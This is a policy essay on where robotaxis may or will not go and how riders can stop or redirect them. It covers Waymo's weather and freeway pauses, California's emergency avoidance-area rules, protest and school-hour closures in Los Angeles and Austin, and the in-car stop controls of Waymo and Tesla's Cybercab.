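On 20 May, during heavy rain in Atlanta, an unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded road and stayed there for about an hour. Waymo said the roads were flooding before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory. The company uses these alerts, along with other signals, to prepare its fleet for dangerous weather.

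Waymo then paused service in Atlanta. It also paused service in Dallas and Houston, but there it acted on a severe weather forecast, before any reported incident. Acting on a forecast will sometimes cancel rides that would have been fine, but a car can end up in the water if the operator waits for an official alert, as happened in Atlanta. An operator therefore also needs a trigger based on what its own cars encounter. Waymo already reroutes its fleet when one car finds a closed road.

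On 21 May, Waymo also stopped using freeways throughout the United States while it updated the software that handles construction zones. Surface-street service continued in the affected cities of San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, so most destinations presumably remained available, though some trips would have taken much longer. In Atlanta, by contrast, the pause made every address in the city unavailable.

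Waymo said it expected to resume freeway routes "soon", and began gradually resuming them about ten weeks later, at the end of July. Tolomia gives no end date for the pauses in Atlanta, Dallas and Houston.

The company could decide when its cars were ready to return to freeways. Its California permit still covered freeways, so the DMV's rules did not require a new application. The work-zone incidents that led to the DMV's freeway ban came just over three months after the return began. It isn't clear whether the same fault had come back, but the sequence shows the weak point of a voluntary restriction, which is that the company judges whether the problem is fixed while under commercial pressure to lift the restriction.

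A restriction imposed by the DMV is harder to lift, because the company has to satisfy the department with evidence. If the restriction took effect immediately, the company can request a hearing within five days, but the restriction stays in force while the company waits. An operator that imposes its own pause could adopt part of this process by writing down that day what evidence would end the pause and who outside the launch team must agree.

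### Avoidance orders from emergency officials

Since 1 July 2026, every company running driverless cars in California has had a legal duty to act on notices of avoidance areas, which Waymo already received from some agencies. The duty comes from a 2024 state law, Assembly Bill 1777, and FindLaw reproduces the resulting section of the Vehicle Code. The DMV built the same requirements into the regulations it adopted on 28 April 2026. An order works as follows:

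1. An agency tells the company that it wants to start sending emergency geofencing messages. The company has 30 business days to provide the information needed to send and receive them.
2. In an emergency, an official sends a message that identifies an area and sets an initial duration. Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can all do this.
3. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
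4. The order lapses when its time runs out, unless an official extends it.

The two-minute limit applies to sending the direction, but the law sets no deadline for the last car to leave. At 25 miles an hour, a car can travel more than 0.8 miles in two minutes, enough to cross a small avoidance area. The California DMV used firmer language in its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), telling the public that any car inside the zone must exit and no more may enter. A fire chief who read only the announcement might expect the street to be empty after two minutes.

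An official can identify the no-go zone by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other customary description, so its boundary may be vague. A dispatcher handling a gas leak may well give only an intersection, but the software needs an exact boundary, so someone at the company has to decide how many blocks to close. The sensible course is to draw the boundary wide at once, then call the dispatcher to refine it.

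The automatic expiry was deliberate. An earlier draft from the California DMV (2025) barred autonomous vehicles from operating in the area until the agency that issued the order authorised travel to resume. SFMTA objected that dispatchers and first responders would have to spend time clearing old orders. Other commenters said the draft went beyond the statute, and the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records that the department agreed and changed the text.

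Under the draft, an order that busy people forgot to lift would have kept cars off a harmless street, perhaps for days. Under the final rule, an order can expire while firefighters are still at work if nobody remembers to extend it, and the cars would then depend on their own ability to recognise an emergency scene. Nothing in the statute stops an operator from keeping the area closed a little longer, as its own temporary restriction, until remote staff have looked at the street or spoken to the dispatcher.

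The company must also run a dedicated phone line for officials to call about individual cars, and answer it within 30 seconds. An official standing near a car must be able to reach staff just as quickly through its voice device. The staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. The 30-second limit is shorter than the response time Waymo typically aims for with passengers.

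The official may still have trouble telling what a stopped car will do next. SFMTA criticised the DMV for dropping a proposal that each car have an indicator, readable from outside, showing when it would remain stopped. The final rules require only an indicator inside the cabin showing that the automated system is engaged. Leaving out the external indicator is a poor choice if a firefighter has to spend half a minute on the phone before dragging a hose past the car.

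A company whose cars violate an avoidance order mainly risks its permit, which the California DMV can restrict or suspend depending on the circumstances. The DMV must give 30 days' written notice before suspending a permit for an ordinary breach of the deployment rules, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. Since July, police have also been able to issue notices of noncompliance for traffic violations.

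Under the statute, the DMV may not renew or reinstate a permit, or approve a larger domain, unless the manufacturer certifies that it fully meets the requirements for the phone line, the voice device and emergency access to the car's controls. This condition does not cover the two-minute duty, which is in a different part of the statute. A company that met the three requirements but sent its geofencing directions late could still certify, although it would risk the DMV's other penalties.

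### A passenger inside the zone or bound for it

Neither the statute nor the deployment rules have a provision for a passenger who is in an avoidance area, or heading to one, when the order arrives. The duties apply to the company and its fleet, whether or not anyone is on board. The California DMV defines a passenger as an occupant who has no role in operating the vehicle but may summon it or enter a destination, and this role doesn't let a passenger cancel an official's order.

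If a rider is headed for the no-go zone, the car should not take them there, because it has a duty to avoid the zone. The company still has to decide where to let them out, whether to offer a ride home, and how much of the fare to charge.

If a car is already inside the zone with a passenger, an instruction to leave suggests that it should drive out with the passenger aboard, but the rules do not settle whether it may stop first to let them out. A passenger who has just seen smoke near their child's school may badly want to get out. The company must at least have a way for passengers to talk to its staff when conditions endanger them.

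Someone on foot inside the zone may want a robotaxi to take them out, but the order, read literally, keeps an empty car from entering to collect them. That is probably right for a gas leak in four city blocks, where most people can walk away and another vehicle would only add to the confusion. It could be a bad result in a wildfire that covers a whole suburb, especially for someone who does not own a car. Under the law, the only way to get a car to them is for an official to direct the company's staff to move one, which requires the official to know about the stranded person and have time to act.

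When a driverless lorry meets a detour that conflicts with its operating limits, the California DMV requires remote staff to follow directions from first responders and traffic control. They may use an alternate route only if the lorry has to keep moving for safety, never for a commercial reason. An operator could adopt a similar rule for passengers, letting a car ask an official for permission to enter a no-go zone to get someone out, but never to complete a fare.

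Other countries offer only partial guidance. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 enables a new legal framework. In June 2026, *Automated vehicles* (2026), a summary of responses to a call for evidence, was still setting out the government's next steps on the safety principles required by the Act.

Germany requires a car to stop at the edge of its approved area, in the safest place it can find. California is less strict, letting each manufacturer propose how its cars will react and judging the proposal as part of the application. The German rule means police officers can expect the same behaviour from every make of car, while California's lets manufacturers plan for cases where the car would do better to keep driving because even the safest place nearby is full of smoke.

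## Disputes over where the service will not go

California's avoidance areas depend on an official's order, but most disputes over where robotaxis will go involve no order. Sometimes the operator chooses to withdraw from an area, and sometimes it refuses a public body's request to withdraw.

### The Los Angeles protest closures

On 8 June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people in downtown Los Angeles slashed the tyres of several Waymo cars, smashed their windows and set them on fire. At least five cars burned, according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025). A Waymo spokesman told Fortune (2025) that passengers had left the cars before the attacks and that no rider or employee was hurt.

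The next day, with guidance from the Los Angeles police, Waymo removed its cars from downtown. It also prevented them from entering the area but continued to serve the rest of Los Angeles, according to 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025). The closure affected downtown residents and workers as well as people heading to the protest, and it created a different problem for riders already on their way there.

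The second closure was much larger. Waymo paused service throughout the city before the "No Kings" demonstrations planned for Saturday 14 June, according to CBS News' *Waymo expands car service suspension ahead of weekend protests in LA* (2025). The app displayed the message "Our service is temporarily paused due to local events". KFI AM 640's *After Cars Torched, Waymo Robotaxis Suspended During "No Kings" Protests* reports that the map beside this notice included Santa Monica, Inglewood, Beverly Hills and Glendale. It also lists San Francisco, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix among the places due to lose service that Saturday. Waymo did not say when service would resume, and its spokeswoman confirmed the suspension but declined to comment further.

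The downtown closure is easy to defend because people had burned cars there the day before. The citywide pause relied on a forecast, and the organisers had called nonviolence a core principle. But they had planned dozens of protests across Southern California, and a march can reach a street that was clear ten minutes earlier, so several small closures might have failed. A one-day pause in Los Angeles seems a reasonable measure against that risk. Extending it to Atlanta and Phoenix, hundreds of miles from the burned cars, needed evidence that Waymo did not make public.

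How large such a closure has to be depends partly on whether people summoned the cars to attack them, which is disputed. Waymo said that its cars were already in the area and that no rider had hailed them to the spot, but FOX LA's *Waymo cars set on fire as Los Angeles immigration raids protests continue* (2025) describes a group that was apparently waiting for them. Blocking pickups near the protest would remove much of the danger if attackers are summoning the cars, but if the cars are only passing through, the operator also has to close the roads to them.

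### School hours in Austin

In Austin, Texas, the school district asked Waymo for a service closure, and Waymo refused. By October 2025, cameras on the district's buses had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses 12 times. The district's lawyer asked the company to pay $2,100 in fines and fix the problem, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. Waymo replied on 5 November that it had updated the software. Five more violations followed. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the bus was still in the road.

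In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD told Waymo to stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company had made deeper software changes and could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. The district had by then counted 19 violations, about 1.5 a week.

Those hours add up to about a third of the day. The letter set no boundary around schools, presumably because buses stop all over the city. Its condition for ending the closure was a guarantee that the operator's cars would never break the law, which no operator could literally give.

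The district's police chief said that Waymo did not accept the district's risk assessment and "respectfully declined to stop operating" (WSMV, *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say*, 2025). Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, argued that its cars safely handled thousands of school bus encounters a week and did so better than human drivers. Blad (2026) quotes him in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, alongside an estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year.

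Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes of school buses a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo accounted for 24 between the start of the school year and mid-January. That tiny share doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer around buses, because it doesn't account for how often they encounter one.

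The district's better argument came from Travis Pickford, assistant chief of its police department, who told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas Waymo's cars kept committing violations. Cars that run the same software share its faults, so ticketing one does not correct the others until the company changes the software.

Waymo tried to fix the problem. In December it tested two cars with seven buses for four hours in a district car park, and issued a software recall the same month. Two or three more violations followed the test. In January a remote assistance agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No" to a prompt from a car, which then passed a bus that had its stop arms out. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that six vehicles in total passed the bus during that stop.

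The district did not get the pause it wanted. Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017, and the district's police could only write tickets, which Waymo paid on time. The police had written 25 tickets by March 2026.

In November 2026 the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator found most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026) reports that Waymo still declines to limit its school-hour service and says it has received no school bus citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holiday.

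The district and Waymo might have agreed more easily on a smaller closure. The district knows when and where its buses stop, and Waymo can route cars around particular streets. Keeping the cars off a street for the few minutes around a scheduled stop would have left most of Austin open. Buses sometimes run late, so the district would have had to share their live locations.

### Airports and unserved neighbourhoods

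In California, an airport can refuse to let robotaxis operate there, a power that Austin's school district lacked. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorises robotaxi services through permits for charter-party carriers, a class that also includes limousine operators. The state's general rules for these carriers forbid them to operate at an airport without the airport's permission.

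San Francisco International Airport gave Waymo access gradually. Waymo had sought access since 2023, and in September 2025 the airport granted it a three-stage pilot permit. Waymo would first test with a human specialist in the car, then carry employees, and finally carry the public. Public rides began in January 2026 at the rental car centre. Travellers take a train from there to the terminals, which those with luggage might reasonably consider a partial refusal.

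Residents of an unserved neighbourhood have a harder time finding out why it has no service. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the territory approved in August 2026 reached the Mexican border, but that Waymo's immediate focus was San Diego. Residents of other newly approved towns could no longer attribute the lack of service to the permit, but they could not find out what was delaying the launch.

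### Riders under 18

California's age rule restricts who can use the service, regardless of destination. A 2020 order from the Commission requires robotaxi companies to ensure that only adults can charter their cars. In March 2026 the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), whose members include drivers for ride-hailing apps, complained that Waymo had broken the order by carrying unaccompanied minors.

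In its reply, as set out in CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026), Waymo admits that minors have ridden alone but argues that the order restricts who may charter a car, not who may ride in it. That would let a parent lawfully book a car for a 15-year-old. Waymo's own rider rules forbid adults to request a car for someone else, so a teenager may face a stricter rule than the one Waymo believes the law imposes.

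Uber and Lyft drivers may not carry unaccompanied minors in California either (KALW, 2026). Waymo argues that the union cannot complain on behalf of drivers who have broken the same rule. The union alleges a competitive injury to those drivers as well as a safety risk.

The companies differ in how they enforce the ban. Under company plans from 2016, reproduced in SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026), an Uber or Lyft driver who suspects that a rider is under 18 may ask their age and cancel the trip. Uber opposed mandatory identity checks, citing a 2006 estimate that as many as 11 per cent of American citizens had no government photo identification. It said these people were more likely to be old, poor or from a minority. An identity check in a robotaxi app could exclude the same people.

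Uber's plan also accepted that a driver who found a teenager alone, and worried about the neighbourhood or the hour, could reasonably complete the trip and report it afterwards so that the company could act against the account holder. A robotaxi has no driver to make that choice, so an operator that wants the same flexibility has to let rider support decide.

The Commission will decide in the union's case whether Waymo broke the order. Final briefs are due on 23 December 2026, and a decision is due within 60 days of submission. In a separate rulemaking, the Commission will decide what qualifications, reporting and safety measures to require of a robotaxi service before it carries minors alone. Waymo already carries teenagers with linked accounts in Phoenix, so the driving is unlikely to be the obstacle in California.

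### What taxi drivers must accept

New York City gives taxi passengers a right that these robotaxi riders lack. Its Administrative Code forbids taxi drivers to refuse, without justifiable grounds, to take a passenger anywhere in the city. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission extends the duty to Westchester and Nassau counties and to Newark Airport. A driver may not refuse a trip because they dislike the destination. The accepted grounds mostly concern the passenger or the state of the cab, such as a passenger who is drunk or disorderly, or a cab that is already occupied.

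In London, a black cab driver who is available for hire must accept a journey within Greater London of up to 12 miles, or up to one hour. For trips starting at Heathrow Airport, the distance limit is 20 miles. This duty comes from the hackney carriage Acts of 1831 and 1853, as amended by later orders. The driver can refuse with a reasonable excuse, and need not stop for someone who hails a moving cab.

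Neither duty covers robotaxis. New York's applies to the driver of a licensed taxicab, and a driverless car booked through an app has no such driver. The city or state would have to write an equivalent duty for the operator.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates permits for automated passenger services and exempts vehicles operating under them from taxi, private hire and bus legislation, so the London cab driver's duty does not apply to them. A service that resembles a taxi or private hire service also needs consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Each permit specifies where the service may run and can include conditions. The authorities could therefore require an operator to accept every lawful trip within its area, but the Act does not impose that duty on every operator.

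California's charter-carrier rules do not require a robotaxi company to accept every destination either. The Commission's 2020 decision included a goal of improving transport for disadvantaged communities, but it did not give residents a right to a ride. Discrimination law still applies, so a company could not use its service map to justify refusing riders because of their race or disability.

Even a strong duty to accept passengers would not bring cabs to unserved neighbourhoods, because it applies only once a cab is there to hail. New York's taxi regulator found that about 95 per cent of yellow-cab pickups took place in Manhattan below 96th Street or at the city's two main airports. In 2013 the city responded with a new class of licence for green taxis, which may pick up street hails only outside the busiest part of Manhattan and away from the airports.

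### The case for each side

Operators can point out that a driverless car is unusually vulnerable in a crowd. A few people standing in front of it can trap its passengers, and there is no driver to talk to the crowd or reverse away. Support staff can speak to frightened riders but cannot get them out. A burning car also endangers other people. FOX LA reports that firefighters in Los Angeles let the cars burn themselves out because of toxic emissions. If a company waited for proof of danger before each closure, a passenger would sometimes be injured first.

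This argument is strongest for a short closure near a known danger. It gets weaker as the area grows, and it cannot justify excluding a quiet suburb from service for years.

Cities and school districts often know things that an operator does not. Austin's officials had bus video, and they had to manage the street when a gunman opened fire downtown on 1 March 2026. They said setting up an area for Waymo's cars to avoid took about half an hour, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders*. One car blocked an ambulance, but a police officer moved it within two minutes of arriving, and emergency officials said it did not significantly hinder the response.

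City council members then asked Waymo to attend a public meeting. The company declined, and one of its directors told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the city already had a direct line to it. A direct line is useful in an emergency, but it doesn't let residents hear the company's reasons.

Local control also has risks. A city could close streets to robotaxis to protect another transport business or to make a protest harder to reach. A local body might also ask for too much, as Austin's school district arguably did. These risks are good reasons to require evidence from public bodies too, but Texas's ban went further and left Austin unable to close streets to robotaxis even when it had evidence.

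Excluded residents have the strongest complaint about procedure. A New Yorker refused by a taxi driver can report the driver, the time and the place, and the regulator can hold a hearing. People who live outside a robotaxi service area have no such refusal to report, even though one company decision may affect 50,000 of them. The harm may be small where buses are frequent and taxis are cheap, but it is much larger for a blind resident who has neither and could get to work alone in a robotaxi.

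Asking robotaxi operators to explain why they do not serve an area seems a modest request, even though an operator can fairly reply that it cannot launch everywhere at once and that a shop does not have to explain why it has no branch in a particular town. Unlike a shop, robotaxis use public roads under permits that few companies hold.

### Five tests for a justified exclusion

The operator should give a reason for closing an area that is specific enough for someone to disprove. For example, it should say "people burned cars on these streets yesterday" rather than "local events." If police have asked the operator to withhold details, it can still say that it closed the area on police advice.

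A forecast can justify closing an area for a day, but a closure that lasts for months needs records of what happened, such as Austin's bus videos. The operator should compare those records with human driving on the same streets.

Whoever sets the boundary should ask whether a smaller one would have prevented the harm. Closing a street only to pickups, or only during certain hours, may be enough.

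A temporary closure should expire on a set date unless someone renews it. If the danger has no obvious end, the order can instead set a measurable condition for lifting the closure.

Austin's figures show how such a condition might work. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, the chance of three school weeks without a violation would be about 1 per cent, if violations occurred independently. Three clean weeks would therefore be good evidence that the rate had fallen, but not proof that violations had stopped, since a fleet with one violation a month would have a roughly even chance of meeting the condition.

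A fleet that stays off the road during school hours cannot build up a clean safety record for those hours. The district could have allowed test cars with a human driver ready to brake, and counted each time the driver had to step in.

**Review.** Someone other than the person who set the boundary should check it, and the people it affects should be able to submit evidence.

The disputes over places fare very differently on these tests:

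| Exclusion | Reason | Evidence | Area | End | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown Los Angeles, June 2025 | Clear | Burned cars | One district | None announced | Police gave guidance |
| All of Los Angeles, 14 June 2025 | Vague | Earlier attacks and planned protests | Whole city | None announced | None announced |
| Austin school hours, requested but refused | Clear | 19 recorded violations | Whole city | A guarantee nobody could give | None proposed |
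| California freeways, November 2026 | Clear | Work-zone incidents | Every freeway in the state | When the DMV accepts new evidence | Company can request a hearing |
| Approved territory without service | General plan to expand gradually | None published for each area | Varies | None | None |

California's freeway ban is broad, but the state has to defend it, which counts in the ban's favor. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard", according to the headline of KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo does not have to defend its voluntary pause in other states in the same way. Its freeway service had covered five of its 13 operating areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

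People in unserved areas fare worst, but a regulator could help them without forcing a company to launch before it is ready. The regulator could require the company to publish its main reason for leaving out each approved area and a date for reconsidering the decision. Residents could then respond to that reason, for example by collecting signatures from people who want rides if the company cited low demand, or by asking the city to fix a dangerous junction. Auditors could also check whether the excluded areas are disproportionately poor.

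## Requests to stop, get out or change destination during a trip

A rider who learns at booking that a robotaxi can't reach an address can still call a taxi from home or a restaurant. If they find out during the trip, the robotaxi can leave them somewhere they didn't choose, perhaps with no pavement, lighting or other transport.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a Waymo ride that Rose Peterson and her fiancé took after the San Francisco fireworks on 4 July 2026. The car rolled over a lit firework, kept going, and then stalled at an intersection. They walked the rest of the way to their hotel, and a five-minute drive took an hour. If the app had declined the trip, they could at least have started walking from a place they had chosen.

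A passenger may instead ask to get out while the car is still driving, and refusing then keeps them inside.

### What a Waymo rider can do

A Waymo rider has four ways to change a trip that has already started:

1. **Change the destination.** The rider can do this in the app or on the in-car screen, even after arriving at the original address.
2. **Pull over.** This ends the trip early. The car confirms the request aloud and on the screen, and tells the rider that it is looking for a safe spot. The rider can cancel.
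3. **Pull ahead.** A rider who dislikes the drop-off point can ask the car to move on to the next eligible place. The screen shows the new spot first, and the rider accepts it or cancels.
4. **Call rider support.** Anyone in the car can use the in-car button, including companions who don't have a Waymo account. The agent sees live information about the trip.

A new destination should go through the same checks as a new booking. If it fails them, the car should keep heading for the original one, so that the rider loses nothing by asking. For example, a rider who tries to switch to a restaurant behind a police cordon should still get to the cinema they first asked for.

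The pull-over control should be more prominent. According to Waymo's *In-car features*, riders can tap it in the app or find it on the in-car screen under cabin preferences, the menu for settings such as temperature and legroom. A rider who feels sick and has a dead phone may not think to look there.

### Why the car may not stop at once

Waymo uses the same method to choose every stopping place, whether for an ordinary drop-off or a minimal risk condition, and congestion is one of the factors. A passenger who has asked to get out may therefore see the car pass several gaps that look suitable.

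The delay between a rider's request to stop and the car stopping depends mostly on the road. At 25 miles an hour, a car reaches a free kerb 300 feet ahead in about eight seconds. At 65 miles an hour, a freeway exit two miles ahead is almost two minutes away, which is a long time for a frightened passenger. A rider who is told only that the car is looking for a safe spot can't tell how long the wait will be. An estimated time and place would help, such as "stopping in 90 seconds, after the next exit".

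At a routine drop-off, a robotaxi can reasonably drive another block to avoid holding up traffic, but a short delay to the cars behind seems to matter much less when a passenger urgently wants to get out. Waymo has a screen prompt for riders who urgently need help, but it alerts staff and does not promise a faster stop.

On a 2024 help page, Waymo warned that its cars might stop in the road if that was the safest option. It asked riders to keep their seat belts on and contact support if this happened.

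### The controls in Tesla's Cybercab

Tesla's Cybercab is a two-seat robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The *Cybercab Rider Guide* (Tesla, September 2026) tells riders to change the destination through the app. A companion without the rider's phone can stop the car but may therefore be unable to redirect it.

Riders can ask the car to pull over from the touchscreen or the app. A physical STOP button between the ceiling lights requests an immediate pull-over, ends the ride and connects the rider to support. As a last resort, a rider can pull the door lever all the way up. This releases the door mechanically, and the car stops in its lane as soon as it safely can. At highway speed it may pull over instead. A light pull does not end the ride.

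The STOP button is a good idea because a passenger can reach it without searching a menu, and a blind passenger can learn where it is. But Tesla's instructions for it are confusing. On one page of the guide, Tesla reserves the button for emergencies, but on another it lists the button among the ways to end a ride when there is no immediate danger. Further down, Tesla warns riders not to use "these methods" unless there is immediate danger, and it is unclear whether this includes the ordinary Pull Over control.

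A more serious drawback of the door lever is that a passenger who uses it to stop the car must release a door while the car is moving. A safer design would have a stop control that leaves the door shut until the car is stationary, and a separate release for when the power fails.

### Rule, fault or missing control

In May 2026, a Waymo carrying Sam Schwartz and his wife stopped about three-tenths of a mile from their hotel in downtown San Francisco and did not continue. According to Business Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Car Stalls, Rider Advised to Use Uber or Lyft* (2026), a support employee told Schwartz that there was a "huge blockage" and that he could request another ride, "probably Uber or Lyft". The couple walked to the hotel, although Schwartz's wife is disabled and has trouble walking long distances. Waymo refunded the fare. The company later said its operations team had restricted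 the area after learning of planned protest activity, but did not respond when asked which protest.

The car made this stop because of a restriction that the operator had deliberately imposed. The operator then had no good way to complete the journey.

The employee's advice was partly right, although it sounds absurd. A replacement Waymo works well if the first car has broken down. But one sent to Schwartz's hotel would have faced the same restriction, so the couple needed a human driver.

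Waymo could perhaps have found the couple one itself. Where its app offers human-driven accessible vans, riders who have mobility needs but don't use a wheelchair can book them too. On another help page from 2024, Waymo promised that if a car could not continue, its Roadside Assistance staff would arrive within a few minutes and drive the rider to the destination. If the street was still open to ordinary traffic, a staff member could have driven the couple to the hotel in the same car. Offering this across a fleet of thousands is expensive, but the operator could reserve it for riders who can't manage the walk.

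There is much less evidence on a case in Santa Monica in August 2026. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Malfunction Causes Passenger Distress in Santa Monica*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes a Waymo that took an incorrect route and did not allow human override, so the passengers had to get out in the street. If the entry is accurate, the lack of an override control made the fault worse. But the entry gives no cause for the wrong route, which could have been a detour, and does not mention whether the passengers tried the pull-over button.

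Mike Johns's ride was more clearly a fault, because his Waymo car drove in circles. He told Fortune that the problem took about five to seven minutes to solve (*A Waymo passenger filmed his self-driving cab losing control*, 2025). Waymo refunded him.

InsideEVs' *'Poor Dude': L.A. Man Spots Someone 'Trapped' Inside a Waymo* may describe the same trip. An Arizona passenger on his way to the airport circled about eight times before a support agent told him to press a button that would end the ride. The car then pulled over beside a pavement. If this was Johns's ride, he had the button he needed but did not know it would help. Software could detect when a car passes the same point for the third time and show the pull-over button on the screen without waiting for a phone call.

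Support staff can sometimes correct a robotaxi's route. ABC7 News' *Waymo detour leaves SF tourist temporarily stuck inside garage with other robotaxis* reports that a car took a passenger named Findling into a multi-storey car park full of driverless vehicles. He reached a Waymo representative, who got the car back on the correct route, although staff couldn't work out why it had gone there.

A drop-off beneath an expressway in Austin is harder to classify because its cause is unconfirmed. The car would have been following a rule if the streets beyond were closed, but the drop-off would be a fault if the map confused the upper and lower roads. Either way, a rider left there needs a way to make the car move on to a better place. The pull-ahead control would work if the next eligible place were out from under the expressway. Otherwise, the rider could change the destination.

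### Should a car ever refuse to stop?

A passenger should always be able to end a trip. The car may refuse to stop in a particular place, but only until it reaches a better one.

Passengers may want to get out for many reasons, such as nausea, a quarrel with a companion or a change of mind. The operator can't check the reason in a few seconds and shouldn't need to. A car that carried on to the original destination despite the request would be holding its passenger against their will. Being able to leave also protects passengers when the car has a fault, because they may notice that it is circling before staff do.

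The main reason not to stop on demand is other people's safety. A door that opens into a cycle lane can injure a cyclist, and a car that stops in a live lane can cause a crash behind it. A passenger who steps out on a freeway is a few feet from vehicles moving at about 65 miles an hour. Even if the passenger accepts that risk, a driver who hits them has not agreed to it. As with the illegal U-turn, a rider cannot override a refusal that protects someone else.

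Delaying the stop respects both interests in most places:

| Where the car is | What it should do when the rider asks to stop |
|---|---|
| City street with a free kerb | Stop there |
| Beside a cycle lane or bus lane | Pass it and use the next safe kerb |
| On a railway crossing | Clear the tracks, then stop |
| Moving freeway lane | Take the next exit, or use a wide shoulder if the need is urgent |
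| Already stationary in traffic | Stay still, warn of approaching vehicles, and let the rider open the door |

"The next safe place" is vague. In a crowded city, software that stops only in a perfect parking space could drive around for ten minutes. The operator should set a time limit for the search, perhaps 30 seconds on a city street, in which a car at 25 miles an hour travels about 1,100 feet. After that, the car should stop in a worse place, such as one that blocks a driveway, provided that nobody is in danger. If it still can't stop, a member of staff should speak to the passenger and help the car find a way out of the traffic.

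A freeway ride in May 2026 shows that continuing a trip can be more dangerous than stopping. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that entered a construction zone where the right lane was closed. Slade told The Star that the car swerved through the cones, accelerated to highway speed in the closed lane and wove past a truck and workers, while highway patrol officers shouted, "Stop, Waymo!" He pressed the support button, but nobody answered until the car had left the highway.

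A support call is a poor substitute for a stop control in such a case. Even if an agent had answered within Waymo's usual 60 seconds, a car going 65 miles an hour could have travelled more than a mile by then. Stopping in the closed lane, with the police already behind the car, might well have been safer than driving past the workers.

But a simple pull-over request might not have helped either, because the software that had misread the construction zone would also have chosen the stopping place. This is a good argument for a physical control that stops the car by a separate, simpler method. A panicking rider could, however, press it in a fast lane with a lorry close behind. Braking gradually with the hazard lights on can reduce that danger but not remove it. Operators would need to test such a control in traffic before offering it on freeways, and until then the case for keeping robotaxis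 off freeways with active roadworks is stronger.

Once a car has stopped, the passenger's freedom to leave should carry more weight. In a January filing with its California regulator, Waymo (2026) said it tells riders in a stuck car to stay seated with their belts fastened, but lets them decide for themselves whether to leave. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* is stricter, asking riders to stay inside after an unexpected stop unless told otherwise.

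Waiting is usually sensible. During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself. That figure includes ordinary traffic delays, however, and the company did not report how many of the cars had passengers. It doesn't justify keeping anyone in. A passenger at a dark junction may see smoke, or a vehicle approaching too fast, before any agent does. The operator should advise people to stay but never lock them in. (When people outside are attacking the car, even stopping may be a mistake, so that case needs its own rules.)

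### When a restriction appears during a trip

California requires operators to plan for some of these situations. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) lists what a passenger safety plan must cover, including safe exit, contact with staff during the ride, and access to these measures for disabled passengers. The list does not include getting an interrupted rider to their destination, so operators have to set their own standard for that. In May, the regulator's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during operational disruptions and found the answer satisfactory.

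The operator should first decide whether a new restriction has to apply to trips already under way. If officials have ordered vehicles to avoid an area, the operator has little choice but to apply the restriction to those trips. When it voluntarily restricts an area because of a planned protest, it can stop taking new bookings and let existing trips finish while the streets are still calm. At 15 miles an hour, the last three-tenths of a mile to Schwartz's hotel would have taken just over a minute. Waymo may have had a reason not to finish the trip, such as a crowd already in the road, but a protest planned for later in the day would not have been reason enough.

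If the trip can't finish as booked, the operator should take these steps:

1. **Warn the rider early.** The system should check each active route as soon as someone adds a restriction, and tell the affected riders at once, on the screen and aloud. A rider who hears about the closure ten minutes away can still change plans. One who hears about it after the car has stopped can't do much.

2. **Offer choices while the car is still moving.** The rider might prefer a drop-off near the edge of the closed area, a different destination or a ride back to the pickup point. Each option should show the walking distance and the likely arrival time. If nobody answers, perhaps because the rider is asleep, the car should head for a safe place outside the restriction and support should call. It should not leave a sleeping passenger at the nearest kerb.

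3. **Choose a stop that this rider can use.** Three-tenths of a mile takes six minutes at a normal walking pace of three miles an hour, but 18 minutes for someone who manages only one. If the rider has chosen to minimise walking, the system should apply that setting to an unplanned stop too, and ask about steps, slopes and lighting if it lacks the information. Waymo's *Accessibility features* also include directions from the drop-off to the final destination, which would help a rider left in an unfamiliar street. For a rider who will need another vehicle, the best stop may be further from the destination, for example outside a hotel with seats in the lobby and room for a taxi to pull in.

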